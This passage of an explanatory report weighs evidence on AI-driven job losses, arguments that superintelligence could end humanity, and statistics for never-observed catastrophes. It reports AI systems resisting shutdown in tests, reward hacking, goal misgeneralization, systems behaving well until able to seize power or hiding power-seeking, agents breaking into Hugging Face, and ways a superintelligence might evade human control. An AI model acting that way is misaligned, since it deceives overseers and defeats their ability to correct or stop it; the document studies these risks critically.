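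Challenger counted 20,992 job cuts attributed to AI in November 2026 and 142,393 since January, according to the German market report *US-Arbeitsmarkt* (2026). The year's total equals about one in every 1,150 employed Americans. Since Challenger began counting AI separately in 2023, the total has reached 214,218, according to the Chinese financial site 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). Goldman Sachs, which makes its own attribution, counted 208,000 from May 2023 to October 2026, according to People Matters. That is close to Challenger's total of about 193,000 to October, but the two counts may well rely on many of the same announcements.

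Both counts depend on deciding why a job was cut, and companies have reasons to misstate the cause. Investors may prefer to hear that a company is adopting AI than that its sales are weak. The investor Marc Andreessen, quoted by Fairlie and Wu, called AI a convenient scapegoat and argued that until December 2025 it wasn't good enough to do the jobs companies were cutting. Other companies may keep quiet about AI to avoid bad publicity. Announced cuts may also take years or never happen. Procter & Gamble, for example, said in November that it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030.

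Monthly counts are also erratic. Employers attributed more than 16 times as many job cuts to AI in November as in October. The range of companies citing AI was perhaps more important than the number of cuts, because it now included consumer goods makers and insurers as well as technology firms. Total announced cuts were still 41% lower in the first 11 months of 2026 than in the same months of 2025. More than half of that fall came from government, which had made huge cuts the year before, so we can learn little about AI from it.

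Layoff counts don't include people whom companies never hired. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a report in which the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and a group called RAISE US tried to estimate these missing jobs. They found that the United States now has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if the growth trend from 2005 to 2019 had continued. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

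The fall of 700,000 is a count, but the 1.5 million is an estimate that assumes the old trend would have continued. The researchers acknowledge that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of it. Some white-collar hiring has recovered, and professional and business services have added 269,000 jobs since October 2025.

In an OECD survey described by People Matters, employers who used AI were more than three times as likely to have added staff as to have cut them. This doesn't show that AI creates jobs, because growing companies may be more likely to adopt it. Among employers who had made AI-related cuts, nearly half said younger workers had suffered more, while 9% said older or more experienced workers had.

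### The record of earlier forecasts

People have predicted mass unemployment from machines many times. In 1964 a committee of American academics and activists warned President Johnson that automation was breaking the link between jobs and income. Unemployment fell from about 5% that year to 3.5% in 1969. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. In 2025 the United States had a shortage of radiologists.

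Altman said in 2023 that jobs were "definitely going to go away, full stop". Garicano, in *Take the ‘messy’ job. It will pay off*, answers that unemployment is only half a percentage point higher than when ChatGPT came out, and lower than at any time between February 1970 and September 1999. Altman gave no date, so these figures don't yet prove him wrong.

The most famous estimate is by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University, who wrote in 2013 that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they first judged whether computers could do all the work in each of 70 occupations. They then trained a statistical model on those judgements and used it to estimate the probability that each of 702 occupations could be automated, based on how much the work required skills such as dexterity, originality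 and persuasion. They counted an occupation as high risk if its probability was above 70%.

Since then the number of Americans in work has risen from about 144 million to about 164 million. This doesn't refute Frey and Osborne, because they estimated what computers would be able to do and explicitly did not predict how many jobs would be lost. Many people who quoted the 47% ignored that distinction. The scores for individual occupations have a mixed record. The number of telemarketers, who scored 99%, fell steeply over the next decade, while the number of accountants and auditors, who scored 94%, grew.

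The 47% estimate also depended on method. In 2016 three economists writing for the OECD, Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn, took into account that people with the same job title often do different tasks, and put the American figure at 9%.

Apart from Altman's, these claims all started from what machines could do or soon would. History is a fair test of whether job losses follow from such capabilities, and so far they often haven't. In most cases the machine did only part of the job.

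Past automation can't show what would happen to employment if machines did every task, because earlier machines did only some tasks. This is true even if high employment followed every past wave. Brynjolfsson and colleagues write that people kept working through earlier waves of technology because human ability is so general, an advantage they would lose if machines became equally general.

In every earlier wave of automation, people could have argued that their machines were different, so the same argument about AI shouldn't carry much weight without evidence of what AI can do. Today's AI still does only part of most jobs, so past automation remains a reasonable guide to the next year or two. It becomes less useful as AI takes over more of the remaining tasks.

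### What would count for and against the warning

About 10 million more Americans would have to become unemployed for the unemployment rate to reach 10%, the low end of Amodei's forecast, by May 2030. That is roughly 240,000 a month, whereas companies announced about 13,000 AI-related job cuts a month in 2026. But unemployment can rise quickly, as it did in 2020, when the pandemic closed businesses and the rate went from 4.4% to 14.8% in one month. A calm labour market in 2026 is therefore weak evidence about unemployment in 2030.

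High unemployment alone wouldn't prove the warning right either, since an ordinary recession would also cause it. In a recession, companies lay people off because they are selling less, whereas if AI were replacing workers on a large scale, companies would be producing more with fewer people. The table lists this and other signs that would help tell the two apart.

| What to watch | Would support the warning | Would count against it |
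|---|---|---|
| Output and employment | Output grows strongly while total employment falls | Employment falls only when output falls |
| Age | The gap spreads to experienced workers | The gap among young workers stops growing or closes while AI keeps improving |
| Hiring and layoffs | Exposed occupations start to lose existing staff, not just new hires | Hiring of beginners recovers |
| Displaced workers | They stay jobless or accept much lower pay | They find other work at similar pay |
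| Use of AI | Firms that adopt AI shrink, and their rivals don't replace the lost jobs | Firms that adopt AI keep or add staff, including beginners |

Differences by age may give the earliest signal. In the ADP records, workers aged 26 to 30 in the most exposed occupations are about five percentage points behind those in the least exposed, a gap that could still be due to chance. If it became as large as the gap among 22- to 25-year-olds, the problem would be hard to dismiss as a bad few years for graduates.

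The strongest evidence against the warning of mass unemployment would come from occupations in which AI can do the whole job for less than a person's wage. The warning would be much harder to defend if most people in those occupations still had their jobs at similar pay several years later. Low unemployment before AI reaches that point is much weaker evidence. Anyone who gives the warning should therefore say in advance which AI abilities they expect to cause mass unemployment, and how soon. Otherwise they can always explain low unemployment by saying that the machines aren't good enough yet.

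## Arguments that superintelligence could end the human species

People who warn of extinction have no equivalent of labour statistics to consult, so they reason from how developers build AI systems today to what a far more capable system would probably do. Some steps in this reasoning have decent evidence, and others have almost none.

### The core argument

The argument starts with the prediction that companies will build very capable systems that plan and act in pursuit of goals. This is the best-supported step, because companies already sell AI agents that work alone for hours, although nobody knows whether improving them will lead to superintelligence.

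The next step in the argument is that training doesn't reliably give a system the goals its developers intended. Developers give a modern AI system a huge number of tasks and adjust it until its behaviour scores well. They don't write its goals in directly, and they can't yet inspect it to find out what goals it has learned. Researchers have seen this go wrong on a small scale in two ways. Sometimes the score is a poor measure of what people want. In 2016 Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then both at OpenAI, described a program that earned points in a boat-racing game by circling and hitting the same targets without finishing the race. In other cases the score measures the right thing, but the system learns the wrong lesson from it. Langosco and colleagues, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), rewarded a program for reaching a coin that always lay at the far right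 of a game level. When they moved the coin, the program often ran past it to the right-hand end.

The next step in the argument is that most goals make power and self-preservation useful. A system can't finish a task if someone switches it off, and extra money or computing power helps with almost any task. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence, and it requires neither malice nor a survival instinct. It applies mainly to goals that take a long time to achieve, since a system whose only goal is to produce its next answer has little use for power. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lists a further precondition, that some systems can identify themselves as AI systems and distinguish training from use. Such a system could behave well until it had a good chance of gaining power. The evidence for this step is much thinner. Some AI systems have resisted shutdown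 in tests, but researchers disagree about how much those tests show.

The last step in the argument is that a superintelligence could win a conflict with humanity, and there is no direct evidence for it. People often support it with an analogy to chimpanzees, whose fate now depends on human decisions because humans are more intelligent. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who then worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, calls this analogy suggestive but far from airtight. Chimpanzees are cleverer than mice but have never controlled them. Chimpanzees also had no say in how humans evolved, whereas people can shape the AI systems they build. Carlsmith still thinks the danger differs in kind from that of other technology, such as a damaged reactor that contaminates a region, because an AI could work out how to stop people from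 containing the harm.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, quoted by Swoboda and colleagues, doubts that a superintelligence would be indifferent to human values, such as the belief that killing everyone is wrong. But a system can understand a value without acting on it. Carlsmith gives the example of a program built to lose at chess. Making it more intelligent would make it better at losing, and learning that people normally prefer to win wouldn't make it try to win.

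### Carlsmith's calculation

Carlsmith turned the argument into six premises about what will happen by 2070. They concern AI systems that can plan, understand what power would let them do, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. Such systems need not be superintelligent. He gave each premise a probability assuming all the earlier ones were true, so multiplying the six probabilities gives the probability that all the premises are true.

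The last two columns of the table are illustrations of what slightly more optimistic and more pessimistic readers might choose.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Product so far | Optimist | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | 50% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 70% | 90% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% | 30% | 50% |
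| Some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 50% | 80% |
| This grows until nearly all humans have permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | 30% | 50% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 90% | 98% |
| **All six** | **5.1%** | | **1.4%** | **14%** |

The optimist and the pessimist each stay within 15 percentage points of Carlsmith on every premise, yet their results differ by a factor of ten. Raising the probability of the third premise from 40% to 50% increases the result by only a quarter, but a similar change to every premise nearly triples it. Carlsmith's own low and high values gave results from about 1% to about 40%, and he wrote that even his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. The calculation is more useful for finding where two people disagree than for measuring the danger.

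He gave the third premise only a 40% probability because developers may be able to train away most of the power-seeking they can observe, and because a system only has to be safe in the situations it actually meets. He expected smaller failures to give some warning before any trillion-dollar disaster, but he doubted that countries would coordinate well enough to respond. He also saw a big gap between $1 trillion of damage, which he equated to about six Hurricane Katrinas, and the defeat of everyone on Earth.

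In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%. Faster progress in AI can't explain the whole increase, because multiplying his earlier probabilities would give only 7.9% even if the first premise were certain. He must also have become more pessimistic about a later premise or given more weight to other routes to catastrophe. He was about to join Anthropic to help design Claude's character when he wrote *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025). In it, he gave a double-digit percentage chance that the technology that companies like Anthropic are building will destroy "the entire future of the human species".

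His 5% is the probability of a catastrophe, which under his sixth premise includes a permanent loss of power that people survive. Swoboda and colleagues, however, describe his scenarios as ultimately ending in extinction. If everyone died in half of these catastrophes, the chance of extinction by this route would be about 2.6%.

### What the multiplication can miss

Multiplying the probabilities of many premises can understate a danger, because the conclusion may be true even if a premise is false. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. Carlsmith therefore treats the product of his six probabilities as a lower bound, and would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that don't fit all six premises.

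Carlsmith leaves out catastrophes that don't involve power-seeking AI. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which an AI system built to design medicines generated thousands of potential chemical weapons, some possibly deadlier than any known. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* puts the chance of an existential catastrophe related to AGI at about 12%, and attributes half of that to routes other than loss of control. Those figures are as subjective as Carlsmith's, but if they are roughly right, considering only AI systems that escape control leaves out about half the risk.

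The number of premises also affects the estimate. People are often reluctant to put any premise above 90%. At 90% each, three premises give a product of 73%, but twelve give 28%. Someone can therefore lower the estimated risk by describing it in more detail, which Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. Carlsmith checked for this by compressing his argument into three premises, to which he gave 65%, 35% and 20%, and the product was again about 5%. This is a weak check because, as he admits, he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six premises.

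Another complaint is that the premises depend on one another. Multiplying their probabilities is still valid if each estimate assumes that the earlier premises are true, but it is hard to imagine having learned that they all are. Suppose the world is equally likely to be careful or careless with AI. In a careless world, there is a 90% chance of a trillion-dollar disaster and a 70% chance that it then grows into a permanent loss of power. In a careful world, the chances are 40% and 10%. The averages are 65% and 40%, the same as Carlsmith's figures, and multiplying them gives 26%. But the true chance of both events is 33.5%, because a disaster on that scale makes it more likely that the world is careless. With that correction, his overall result would rise from 5.1% to 6.6%. Carlsmith did mean his 40% to take the earlier premises into account, so he may have avoided this error.

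He also had two general reasons to suspect that his estimate was too high. Predictions this specific usually turn out to be wrong, and most of the people he discussed the subject with were already worried about it. He tried to adjust his figures for both, but had no precise way to do so.

### The claim that everyone would die

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the much stronger claim that every human will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like today's methods and understanding. In Carlsmith's terms, they are close to certain of every premise after the first. Even 95% for each of those five premises would give only a 77% chance that all of them hold, so their position requires great confidence.

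They would object that this arithmetic misrepresents their argument, because they think many routes lead to the same outcome. Someone playing a top chess program can predict that she will lose without being able to predict the program's moves.

Yudkowsky and Soares base their argument that a superintelligence would have bad goals partly on evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, and a taste for sugar helped because sugary food contained energy. People now drink soda with sweeteners that contain almost none, and use contraception. Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to produce similar results, giving a system preferences that match its developers' wishes only under the conditions of training. Even without hating anyone, a superintelligence with such preferences could use the land and energy that people live on for something else, and it would have a reason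 to stop them from building a rival.

The best objection to comparing AI training with evolution is that evolution never inspected its results or tried to correct them. Developers can test a system, retrain it and limit what it does, and they will have years of practice on weaker systems. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that training against visible power-seeking also rewards a system for hiding it, and that tests on a system too weak to take over can't show how a stronger one would behave when it could. Their reply is a good reason not to rely on tests alone, but it doesn't show that developers will almost certainly fail. Showing that would require knowing how goals form in systems nobody has built. *Success without dignity* argues, in response to Yudkowsky, that humanity has a "nontrivial" chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the research field devoted to preventing one stops growing and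 makes no surprising discoveries.

### AI as a normal technology

People who disagree strongly about extinction could still share the same values. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used several AI models to break down guests' arguments on Lex Fridman's podcast. Of the 209 conclusions they found about existential risk, 106 were pessimistic and 87 optimistic. The two sides differed mainly in their forecasts and beliefs about cause and effect.

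The AI researcher Yann LeCun expects personal AI assistants to block manipulation by other AI systems, much as spam filters block junk mail. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks permanent control would require software that stays free of errors for a century or more while modifying itself. Both regard extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now, but they disagree about how fast it will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. The analysis suggests that evidence could in principle settle much of the argument, though it covers guests on a single podcast, and the AI models had to supply at least one unstated premise for about three-quarters of conclusions on all topics.

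The most developed optimistic forecast is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did. Factory owners took about 40 years to gain much from electric motors because they had to redesign their buildings and ways of working. Hospitals and other places where mistakes are dangerous adopt new tools even more slowly. On this view, people will have time to notice and fix problems before AI systems control anything essential.

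Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish a system's capability, such as its skill at planning, from its power, which depends on the access people give it. They would therefore rely less on giving AI systems the right goals and more on ordinary safeguards, such as limited permissions, monitoring, automatic cut-offs and human approval. They also doubt that a system would seize the world's resources by taking an instruction too literally, because a system with such poor judgement would fail at much simpler jobs first, and nobody would trust it with important ones.

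Carlsmith agrees that people won't knowingly use a system that is obviously useless or disobedient, but he worries about one that passes every test. He imagines scientists breeding chimpanzees that are cleverer than humans and that design vaccines and win elections in exchange for food. During a pandemic, the pressure to use them would be enormous, and anyone who refused would fall behind those who used them. The same pressure could lead companies to loosen the restrictions on an AI system one at a time. He concedes that competition doesn't always have this effect. Drug companies compete fiercely, but regulation and legal liability have kept their safety standards fairly high.

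Slow adoption is also less reassuring for AI research, because an AI company can use a new system in its own offices without waiting for hospitals or factories to adopt it. An AI system can also affect organisations that never adopted it, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast is well supported for how most businesses take up new technology, but it offers a much weaker guarantee about a few companies that are trying to automate their own research.

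### The difficulty of killing everyone

Killing every human would be extraordinarily hard. People live on remote islands and in Antarctic research stations, and even the Black Death, which killed perhaps a third to a half of Europeans, left most of humanity alive. In *The Illusion of AI's Existential Risk* (2023), four AI researchers, including Richards and Agüera y Arcas, argue that AI also depends on humans for electricity, chips and repairs. They think a superintelligence would recognise this and protect people, much as people have reason to protect the plants that produce their oxygen. A superintelligence could do without humans only after machines had taken over mining, shipping, chip-making and construction.

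AI's dependence on human labor is a strong argument against a sudden attack in the near future, since a system that destroyed its own power supply would soon stop working. But this dependence protects people only while it lasts. If robots eventually do all that work, the reason to preserve humans goes away, and a system with long-term goals could cooperate until then. A system that controlled its own industry could also keep looking for survivors, unlike a disease. It could also cause an existential catastrophe without killing everyone.

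Richards and colleagues also reject the idea that more intelligent species naturally wipe out less intelligent ones. In the Late Devonian period, the spread of plants changed the atmosphere and may have helped cause the loss of three-quarters of all species, presumably including many that were more intelligent than plants. The example counts against the chimpanzee analogy, but it also supports part of Yudkowsky and Soares's case, because the plants had no hostile intentions and any harm they did came from changing the environment.

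### Human mistakes and chances to intervene

Swoboda and colleagues examined two more arguments against focusing on extinction. One, which they call the argument from human frailty, is that AI endangers humanity only when people are careless, overconfident or malicious. On this view, people already have good reasons to reduce those failings, so they need to spend little on studying a takeover by superintelligence.

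Swoboda and colleagues answer that researchers working separately could each act sensibly and still create a danger when someone combines their results. A defender of the argument could reply that failing to coordinate is also a human failing. But if every harm from technology counts as a human failing, the argument doesn't help anyone decide what to do. To learn which failings matter most, people have to study how a catastrophe might happen, which is the research the argument was supposed to make unnecessary. The argument is also about where to spend money, and its opening premise is that AI could endanger humanity, so it gives no reason to think extinction unlikely.

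The other argument, that people would have chances to intervene, does bear on how likely extinction is. Before a superintelligence could kill everyone, people would have to build it, give it resources, automate the economy and fail to switch it off. Richards and colleagues see each stage as a chance to stop. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a doomsday computer was "don't build one". In 2016 Eric Schmidt, who had previously run Google, suggested that people would notice an AI trying to destroy them and turn it off. By 2023 he was warning of existential risk, though mainly from malicious people.

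Swoboda and colleagues think it would be too late to intervene once a superintelligence existed, because it could make money on financial markets, hack into networks, manipulate people and leave copies of itself in many places. This argument partly assumes what it needs to prove. A superintelligence would by definition be better than people at planning and persuasion, but it doesn't follow that it could get into a weapon that isn't connected to any network, or build a factory quickly. Still, it would be unwise to rely on outwitting it after it had started to resist.

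They find it more promising to stop before anyone builds a superintelligence, but people would have to recognise the danger in time and cooperate. Developers have often failed to predict what a new model could do. When the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading company joined it. Anthropic's decision in November 2026 to delay its next model by at least six weeks shows that a company can stop for a while, but it is much weaker evidence that every company would stop for as long as necessary.

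### Losing control without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes how AI could lead to catastrophe without any AI system seizing power. The process starts with an economy that no longer needs human labour, which is where the jobs warning ends.

Governments and companies depend on people, which is partly why they serve them. A government needs workers to pay taxes, soldiers to fight and officials to carry out its orders, so it has reasons to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably content. Workers can strike, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI systems did all this work, a government could get its revenue from data centres and ignore a strike. Citizens might still vote, but AI systems would produce much of the news and argument that shaped their votes, and the owners of those systems could pay for more of it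 than anyone else.

Each loss of influence would make the next one easier. Companies with more of the wealth could lobby for rules that suited them, which could further reduce people's share. David Krueger, who co-wrote the paper, says in Merion West's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?* that competition pushes everyone to keep producing more, even when the result isn't really in anybody's interest. In the worst case, people could lose the land, energy and food they need to survive because they could neither pay for them nor force anyone to provide them.

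Critics can point out that people often keep their influence without working. Retired people vote in large numbers and protect their pensions effectively. Norway earns a great deal from oil, which needs few workers, yet it remains a democracy and saves much of the money for its citizens. People could also own shares in the machines and use their own AI systems to defend their interests.

Kulveit and colleagues' argument suggests the reply that pensioners live in countries that still depend on workers, many of them the pensioners' own children, and that Norway's government still needs people to staff its ministries and army. No country has ever been able to do without nearly all of its people, so neither example shows what would happen if one could. Norway does show that strong institutions can survive one source of wealth that needs little labour, which is a good reason to settle who will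 own the machines while workers can still bargain.

The early part of this argument is plausible, because governments with easy income from oil or minerals have often neglected their citizens. The claim that people could never recover their influence is much more speculative, and extinction would require still more to go wrong. Kulveit and colleagues give no probability for either. Some of the decline in people's influence would be visible as it happened, for example in the share of tax revenue that comes from wages or the number of people a government needs to run its army.

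## What statistics can infer from a catastrophe that has not happened

AI has never caused an existential catastrophe, but a short record without accidents gives very little reassurance, and statisticians can calculate how much. According to *What to Do When Nothing Has Happened?* (2011), people reviewing the safety of a chemical plant sometimes read too much into such a record, arguing that an accident's rate must be zero because the accident has never happened.

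### The rule of three

Suppose a surgeon has performed an operation 100 times and no patient has died. The risk of death could still be 1%, because a surgeon with that rate would get through 100 operations without a death 37% of the time. It is very unlikely to be 10%, because the chance of a clean record would then be about one in 38,000. Statisticians usually set the cutoff at the rate that would produce a clean record only 5% of the time, and call it the 95% upper limit.

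If trials are independent and each has the same probability *p* of the event, the chance of *n* trials without it is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 100 operations without the event, the limit is 3%. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained this "rule of three" to doctors in a 1983 paper, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* When surgeons later began reporting keyhole operations with no deaths, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded them in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* that the true death rate could still be as high as 3/*n*.

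If each year is a trial and the event is human extinction caused by AI, the four years in which people have used chatbots widely give a limit of 3/4, or 0.75 a year. Counting all seventy years since AI research began as a named field, at a Dartmouth College workshop in 1956, gives 3/70, or about 0.04 a year.

Four trials are too few for the simple formula, which Eypasch and colleagues recommend only for more than 30 trials. Richard Browne, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems Comments and Replies*, suggests 3/(*n* + 1.7), which stays within about 1% of the exact answer with as few as four trials and gives 53% for four years. That is compatible with the simple formula's 0.75, because if extinctions could recur at a steady rate of 0.75 a year, the chance of at least one in any given year would be 53%.

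Neither figure is a forecast. Four years without a catastrophe can't rule out any yearly risk from zero to 53%. People who treat the upper limit as an estimate can make bad decisions. Suppose five of the 10,000 patients who took an old drug died, a rate of 0.05%, and none of the 100 who took a new drug did. The new drug's upper limit is 3%, so someone who compares it with the old drug's observed rate will think the new drug is 60 times as dangerous. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns against mixing methods this way and adds that combining several such limits compounds the pessimism.

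### Laplace's rule and the choice of trial

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for estimating the probability of an event, even one that has never happened. He assumed that every probability from 0 to 1 was equally plausible before the first trial. If the event has happened *k* times in *n* trials, the rule gives a probability of (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2) that it will happen in the next one. This is the same as adding two trials to the record, one with the event and one without. If each year counts as a trial, four years of chatbots without an extinction give a probability of (0 + 1)/(4 + 2), or 1/6, for the next year, and seventy years of AI research give 1/72.

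The table adds two other choices of trial. The figure of 200,000 years is a rough age for our species.

| What counts as a trial | Trials so far without extinction | Upper limit from the rule of three | Estimate from Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year of widely used chatbots | 4 | 0.75 | 1/6 |
| A year of AI research | 70 | 0.04 | 1/72 |
| A year of human existence | 200,000 | 0.000015 | 1/200,002 |
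| Building a superintelligence | 0 | None | 1/2 |

All four rows describe the same world, yet the estimates run from one in two to one in 200,002. Splitting a period more finely hardly matters. If the four years are counted as 48 months, the rule of three gives 0.0625 a month, which is still 0.75 a year. The answer changes when someone chooses a different stretch of history as relevant, and neither formula shows which stretch to choose.

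Both formulas also assume that the probability is the same in every trial. This is roughly true when one surgeon does the same operation on similar patients. It isn't true of AI research, because the programs of 1956 could not have killed everyone. Including those early years makes the record longer but no more informative, much as forty years of safe driving are little help in predicting how someone's first flight as a pilot will go. Today's systems are also much weaker than a superintelligence would be. The relevant row of the table is therefore the last one, where the rule of three sets no limit and Laplace's rule returns the 50% it assumed at the start.

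Another common starting assumption, named after the statistician Harold Jeffreys, gives 1/10 instead of 1/6 for the four years and 1/142 instead of 1/72 for the seventy. The two estimates would still differ by a factor of about two after a million years without a catastrophe. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* points out that starting assumptions meant to be neutral can lead to conflicting advice when an event has never happened. It recommends starting from what people already know about the danger, stated candidly rather than with deliberate caution. For superintelligence, that knowledge consists mostly of arguments about how AI systems form goals and what they could do. A statistician can combine these arguments with a clean record, but the arguments will determine nearly all of the result.

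Doctors can also miss side effects. When a study reports that a drug caused no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked and for how long. Nobody could overlook human extinction, but people could overlook the early part of a gradual loss of control, so a count of zero existential catastrophes is a little less certain than a count of zero extinctions.

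### Which past cases to count

Forecasters who have no record of an event often look for a set of similar events, known as a reference class. Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, gathered data on wars, famines, epidemics, forced labour and natural disasters. He found 11 events since 1500 that killed at least 1% of humanity within a decade, all of them wars, famines or epidemics. That implies a chance of about 2% a year. Events that killed at least 10% were about a tenth as common, which puts the chance of one in the next 25 years at about 5%.

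These figures are rough because historians know far more about recent disasters than about old ones, and many of the death tolls are guesses. The number of catastrophes per decade has fallen since about 1950, perhaps because farming improved and large wars became rarer, so an average over five centuries may be too high for today.

The count is also of little use for estimating the risk of extinction. In Steinhardt's data, disasters ten times as deadly are about ten times as rare. If that pattern continued up to the death of everyone, the risk of extinction would be 0.02% a year, or about 2% a century. Steinhardt doesn't extend it that far, and human history suggests he is right not to. At 0.02% a year, we would expect about 40 extinctions in 200,000 years of human history. Either the last survivors are much harder to kill than the pattern implies, or the pattern holds only in the crowded,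 connected world of recent centuries.

Steinhardt's other reference class is the extinction of species. Judging by fossils, a typical species has about a one-in-a-million chance of dying out each year, so about 4% of mammals should have disappeared between 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, but by his figures about 34% did. Human hunting was probably the main cause outside the islands, with changes in climate making the losses worse. Most predators don't exterminate their prey, because the prey evolve defences and the predators starve when prey become scarce. Humans could live on many foods, hunt in coordinated groups and move into places where animals had no defences against them, so they could hunt one species to extinction while living on others.

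Estimates of the risk from superintelligence depend heavily on whether it is classed with inventions or with newly arrived predators. Steinhardt notes that no technology has yet directly caused a catastrophe on his scale. If someone counts 100 major technologies, none of which caused extinction, Laplace's rule gives the next one a risk of about 1%. Someone who thinks of superintelligence as a species arriving among less capable ones will expect a much higher risk. But Narayanan and Kapoor would reject the comparison with predators because they expect AI to remain a tool under human control, while Yudkowsky and Soares would reject the comparison with inventions because no earlier tool made plans of its own. People therefore have to settle much of the argument about superintelligence before they can choose a class.

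Steinhardt used both the safe record of other technologies, which lowered his estimate, and AI's ability to copy itself, adapt and coordinate, which raised it. Counting past disasters gave a 5% chance of one that kills at least a tenth of humanity within 25 years, and he judged that AI would add about 10 percentage points.

*An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) reviewed 67 published claims about 13 kinds of hazard. Every source it found on AI relied at least partly on subjective opinion. Having some data doesn't guarantee agreement. Two groups estimated the risk that influenza research would start a pandemic. Both used the same simple model, which multiplied the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that it would spread, but their answers differed by a factor of more than ten million.

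The "doomsday argument" estimates the chance of extinction without choosing a class of dangers. It assumes that we live at a random point in humanity's whole history, so there is a 2.5% chance that we are in the last 2.5% of it. Humanity is about 200,000 years old, so being in that last part would mean having at most about 5,100 years left. The argument therefore puts the chance of extinction within 5,100 years at 2.5%. Beard and colleagues found that other versions put the chance of extinction in the next century alone as high as 20%. None of these estimates would change if computers had never been invented, which is a good reason not to use them to judge the danger from AI.

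### Whether survival is evidence of safety

It may seem unfair to use humanity's long survival to rule out an extinction risk of 0.02% a year, because anyone alive to check the record will find that their own species has survived, however dangerous their planet is. Philosophers call this an observation selection effect.

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) shows how a geological record that only survivors can examine could mislead people about supervolcanoes. In its example, a giant eruption has a 50% chance of happening in a million years, and humans have a 10% chance of surviving one. Out of 1,000 such planets, about 500 would avoid an eruption, and people would survive on about 50 of the others. Only those 50 of the 550 planets with people left to examine the rocks would have traces of an eruption. People who relied on the rocks would therefore put the risk at about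 9%, when it is really 50%, or 5.5 times as high.

The bias is larger for deadlier events. For events that would certainly kill everyone, Ćirković and colleagues write that "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates". They use the term "anthropic shadow" for the part of history that nobody could have lived to observe.

The Oxford philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that this reasoning ignores the evidence that long survival provides. In the volcano example, a species facing a 50% chance of an eruption per period would have about a one-in-160,000 chance of surviving 20 periods. If the chance of an eruption were one in 11, it would survive all 20 about 18% of the time. People who have survived that long and find eruptions at a rate of one in 11 therefore have strong evidence against the 50% figure. Survivors tend to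 see fewer eruptions than the true rate would suggest, but worlds with high rates have far fewer long-term survivors, and Thomas shows that these two effects cancel out. Over a long enough record, the frequency that people observe is a good estimate of the true one.

Thomas also imagines Jill, who lives on Mars, where eruptions on Earth can't harm her. She learns that life on Earth has lasted a very long time without a fatal eruption, and she can obviously conclude that fatal eruptions are rare. Jack lives on Earth and knows the same facts. Unlike Jill, he could never have observed a fatal eruption in Earth's past, but Thomas argues that this doesn't change what the facts support.

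The other side usually makes a comparison with a fishing net. If the net's holes are six inches wide, catching only large fish is no evidence about whether the pond contains small ones. Thomas answers that this depends on why the net has large holes. If someone had designed it to catch every fish in the pond, the large holes would be good evidence that there were no small fish. Human existence resembles the net designed for the pond, because whether people are still here depends partly on how dangerous the planet is.

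Thomas seems to have the stronger case, although he accepts that it depends on a contested question about how to use probabilities when chance events affect how many people exist. If he is right, humanity's long survival is strong evidence that the risk of extinction from asteroids and volcanoes is low. In 2019 Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall calculated that humanity would be about a million times more likely to survive 200,000 years if the annual risk of extinction were one in 100 million than if it were one in 14,000. They worried that observer selection might bias such estimates, but Thomas argues that the result stands.

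The same history is much less reassuring about AI, because no superintelligence existed in any of those years. Ćirković and colleagues focus mainly on natural dangers, and note that the distant past generally provides little information about dangers people create. Even if Thomas has removed the anthropic shadow completely, the last row of the table still has zero trials.

### When a reassuring argument may be wrong

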